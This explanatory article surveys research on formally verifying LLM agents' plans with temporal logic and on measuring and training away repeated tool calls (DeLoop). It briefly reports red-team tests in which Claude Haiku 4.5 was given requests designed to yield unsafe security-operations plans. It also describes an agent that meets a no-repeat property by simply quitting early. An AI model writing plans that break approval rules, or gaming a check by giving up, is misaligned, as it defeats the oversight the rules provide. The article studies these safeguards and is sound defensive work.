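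The formulas come from fixed templates. Besides AF done for termination, these are the main ones about progress:

| Template | Reading |
|---|---|
| AF call_a | every run calls tool a |
| AG(call_a → AF call_b) | every call to a leads to a call to b |
| EF call_a | some run calls a |
| AG(call_a → EF call_b) | after a call to a, a call to b stays possible |

If either of the first two templates is true of the transition system, it is also true of the plan, because these templates use only the path quantifier A. The last two templates can be true of the transition system but false of the plan. For example, suppose a plan changes a password only if an amount is both above 100 and below 50. No amount can meet that condition, so the plan never changes the password. But the transition system omits the condition, so EF call_update_password is true there.

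One of the examples in Nikolaou and colleagues' paper needs branching-time logic, although they remark that linear-time logic would have been enough for their examples. In it, a user asks the agent to look through recent transactions and change the password if anything seems suspicious. The tool turns this into a formula of the last kind, which requires that changing the password stays possible after the agent has read the transactions. LTL can't express this, for the same reason that it can't express AG EF p.

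### Seven rules for a security team

The remark does hold for the paper's main test, an agent that handles alerts in a security operations center. It must follow seven rules, given here with shortened labels:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Confirm which computer is affected before isolating it | A[¬isolate U confirmed] |
| Get approval before strong actions | AG((isolate ∨ block ∨ disable) → approval requested) |
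| Isolate the computer | AF isolate |
| Resolve or escalate every ticket | AG(create ticket → AF(resolve ∨ escalate)) |
| Don't isolate immediately after scanning attachments | AG(scan → AX ¬isolate) |
| Open a ticket before strong actions | AG((isolate ∨ escalate ∨ request approval) → ticket created) |
| Don't block an untrusted IP address | AG(block → ¬tainted) |

The rules about isolating the computer and closing tickets require progress. The rule about confirmation does too, because U requires its second part to eventually become true. A plan that never confirms the computer violates this rule, even if it never isolates anything.

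Nikolaou and colleagues wrote one safe plan and seven unsafe variants, one to break each rule. Their tool rejected all seven variants, while a simplified version of CaMeL's own checks caught only the one with the untrusted address. The researchers expected this difference because they chose rules that CaMeL wasn't designed to enforce. In four more tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the plans in response to requests designed to produce bad ones, and the tool caught all four.

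Another experiment tested whether the tool can derive the right formula from a written request or rule. A language model chooses a template and fills in the tool names, and ordinary code then produces the formula. In 20 controlled cases, the researchers checked each formula on one correct and one faulty plan, both written by hand. The tool accepted all 20 correct plans and rejected all 20 faulty ones, and all its formulas were equivalent to handwritten ones. Only two of the cases use the forms AF call_a and AG(call_a → AF call_b), so the experiment gives little evidence about guaranteed progress.

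The labels also record tool calls rather than their results, so a proof of AF resolve doesn't guarantee that the incident is resolved. The approval rule only requires the agent to have *requested* approval, and the safe plan isolates the computer whatever the answer is. A more careful plan would isolate it only if the team agreed, but this would violate AF isolate because the computer stays connected on one branch. Nikolaou and colleagues note that CaMeL can still reject an accepted plan while it runs, so even a correct call may not happen.

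### When the plan contains a loop

The safe plan consists of eight tool calls in a row, with no branches or loops. It has only one path, so it doesn't test what happens when a plan repeats something. Suppose instead that a plan scans each attachment of an email and then finishes. If the loop is a free choice between continuing and leaving, the transitions are:

- start → scan, or start → done
- scan → scan, or scan → done
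- done → done

AF done is false because an abstract path can stay at "scan" forever. This loop is spurious, since the real plan stops after the last attachment as long as each scan finishes. The same happens with any plan that has a reachable loop, even one that runs only three times. Other progress rules can fail too. If the plan creates a ticket before the loop and resolves it afterwards, the rule about tickets fails because the abstract path never leaves the loop.

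CaMeL's version of Python excludes arbitrary while-loops, so most of these counterexamples are probably spurious. The tool would then ask the language model to repair a correct plan. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment of loops may block some safe plans. They don't mention a fairness constraint that would prevent this, and their reported tests don't include AF done.

One repair is to require every path to be outside the loop infinitely often. This excludes only the path that stays at "scan" forever, so AF done becomes true. The constraint is safe for a loop over a finite list, which always ends, but for a loop that repeats a query until it succeeds, it would assume that the query eventually succeeds. Such a loop needs a cap on the number of attempts, and AF done then means only that the plan ends, whether or not the query succeeded.

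A fairness constraint also shouldn't make every progress rule true. Suppose a plan loops over a list of computers and isolates each one, but the list may be empty. The path that skips the loop never isolates anything, so AF isolate is false with or without the constraint. This counterexample is a run that can actually happen.

### Plans in ordinary language

Many plans exist only as text, so there is no program to translate. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn such a plan into a Kripke structure and the expected behavior into an LTL formula, then runs a model checker on them. On a simplified set of planning problems, GPT-5 reached an F1 score of 96.3 percent, a measure that combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of actual cases that are found.

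This score measures how well the whole procedure classifies plans. It doesn't show that the Kripke structure contains everything the plan allows, and a single missing transition can hide a loop. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, identifies translation as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 25 to 34 percent of translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

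### How often agents repeat themselves

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measures how often language models repeat themselves, which none of these checks does. It counts a step as a repeat if the agent has already made the same tool call with the same arguments and received exactly the same result. It counts a run as a loop if it contains at least one repeat, even if the agent repeats a single call and then continues normally.

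Most of the tests use CodeGym, a collection of programming problems that an agent solves through tool calls, with a limit of 30 rounds. In one run, the agent had to count groups of servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same one each time, because it hadn't marked that server as visited.

The researchers also compared agents that see their full history with agents whose older history is summarized to save space. These are the shares of runs with at least one repeat:

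| Language model | Full history | Summarized history |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% |

Summaries increased repetition for every model except Llama. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, repetition increased by a factor of 1.9 when runs with and without summaries are compared on the same tasks. The paper's headline factor is 2.9, but it compares all runs with full history to only the runs long enough to need a summary.

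One reason for the increase is that a summary can omit what the agent has already done. Chen and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at 300 points and sampled its next action with and without the record of its latest call. The model repeated the call 3.3 percent of the time with the record and 48.8 percent without it. But missing information can't explain the repeats with full history, because the transcript still contains the earlier call.

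Runs with repeats also fail more often. With summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48 percent of runs with a repeat and in 12 percent of the others. This doesn't prove that repeats cause failures, because harder tasks may lead to both. About half of the runs with a repeat still succeeded, so a repeat isn't proof of a stall.

### Training agents not to repeat

DeLoop uses these repeats as training data. For each one, it looks for the first later step in the same run where the agent does something else that isn't a repeat. It then trains the language model to prefer that action to the repeated one, without using any information on whether the run succeeded. These are the results with summarized history:

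| Language model | Runs with a repeat | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% | 17.5 → 5.7 |

The two larger Qwen models solved clearly more tasks. Qwen3-8B repeated itself far less but solved hardly any more tasks, so it mostly gained speed.

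An agent can also avoid repeats by giving up. With a higher learning rate, only 0.7 percent of Qwen3-8B's runs contained a repeat, but the average run lasted 1.6 steps and the share of solved tasks fell to 19.3 percent. "The agent never repeats a call" is a safety property, and an agent that stops at once satisfies it. But shorter runs don't explain the whole effect of the standard training, which also reduced the share of repeats among steps 5 to 9 from 22.3 to 4.1 percent in runs that got that far.

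An external program that blocks repeated calls helped less. The one Chen and colleagues tested returns the earlier result with a warning. Qwen3-8B still tried to repeat a call in 71 percent of tasks, about as often as without the program, and solved no more tasks.

### Repetition and polling

Some repetition is useful. An agent waiting for a long computation has to check repeatedly whether it has finished (polling). The rule in DeLoop allows this as long as the answer changes. Before training, 10.6 percent of Qwen3-8B's steps were repeated calls that returned something new, and 24.9 percent were repeated calls that returned the same answer. Training reduced these to 5.8 and 2.5 percent, so it removed mostly useless calls but also some informative ones.

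The rule still misclassifies some polling. If a service returns "still running" five times, the last four calls count as repeats, even though the agent can do nothing more useful. If each response includes the current time, none of the calls count as repeats, even if the service has crashed. Whether the agent should keep polling depends on whether the computation will ever finish, which the calls and responses so far may not show.

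### What a recorded run can refute

Researchers can also check temporal formulas on the record of a finished run. Since paths in CTL and ordinary LTL are infinite, this requires a version of the logic for finite sequences. Dantas and colleagues use one to define a safe plan.

In this version, "eventually done" is false if the record ends before the agent reaches "done". That result doesn't refute AF done, because the agent might have finished later.

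For repeated progress, the finite version departs even further from the usual meaning. GF progress requires that from every point in the record, progress occurs then or later. Nothing follows the last point, so progress must occur there, and if it does, the formula holds at every earlier point too. On a finite record, GF progress therefore means only that the last state is a progress state. An agent can stall for a thousand steps and still pass if it then makes progress at the final step, but it fails if it makes progress at every step except the last.

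A repeated call in the record doesn't prove that the agent is stuck either. When Chen and colleagues ended each run as soon as a detector flagged the agent as stuck, Qwen3-8B solved 21.7 percent of tasks instead of 25.1 percent. The difference is only about ten tasks out of 300, so chance may account for part of it, but it suggests that some of the flagged agents would have recovered.
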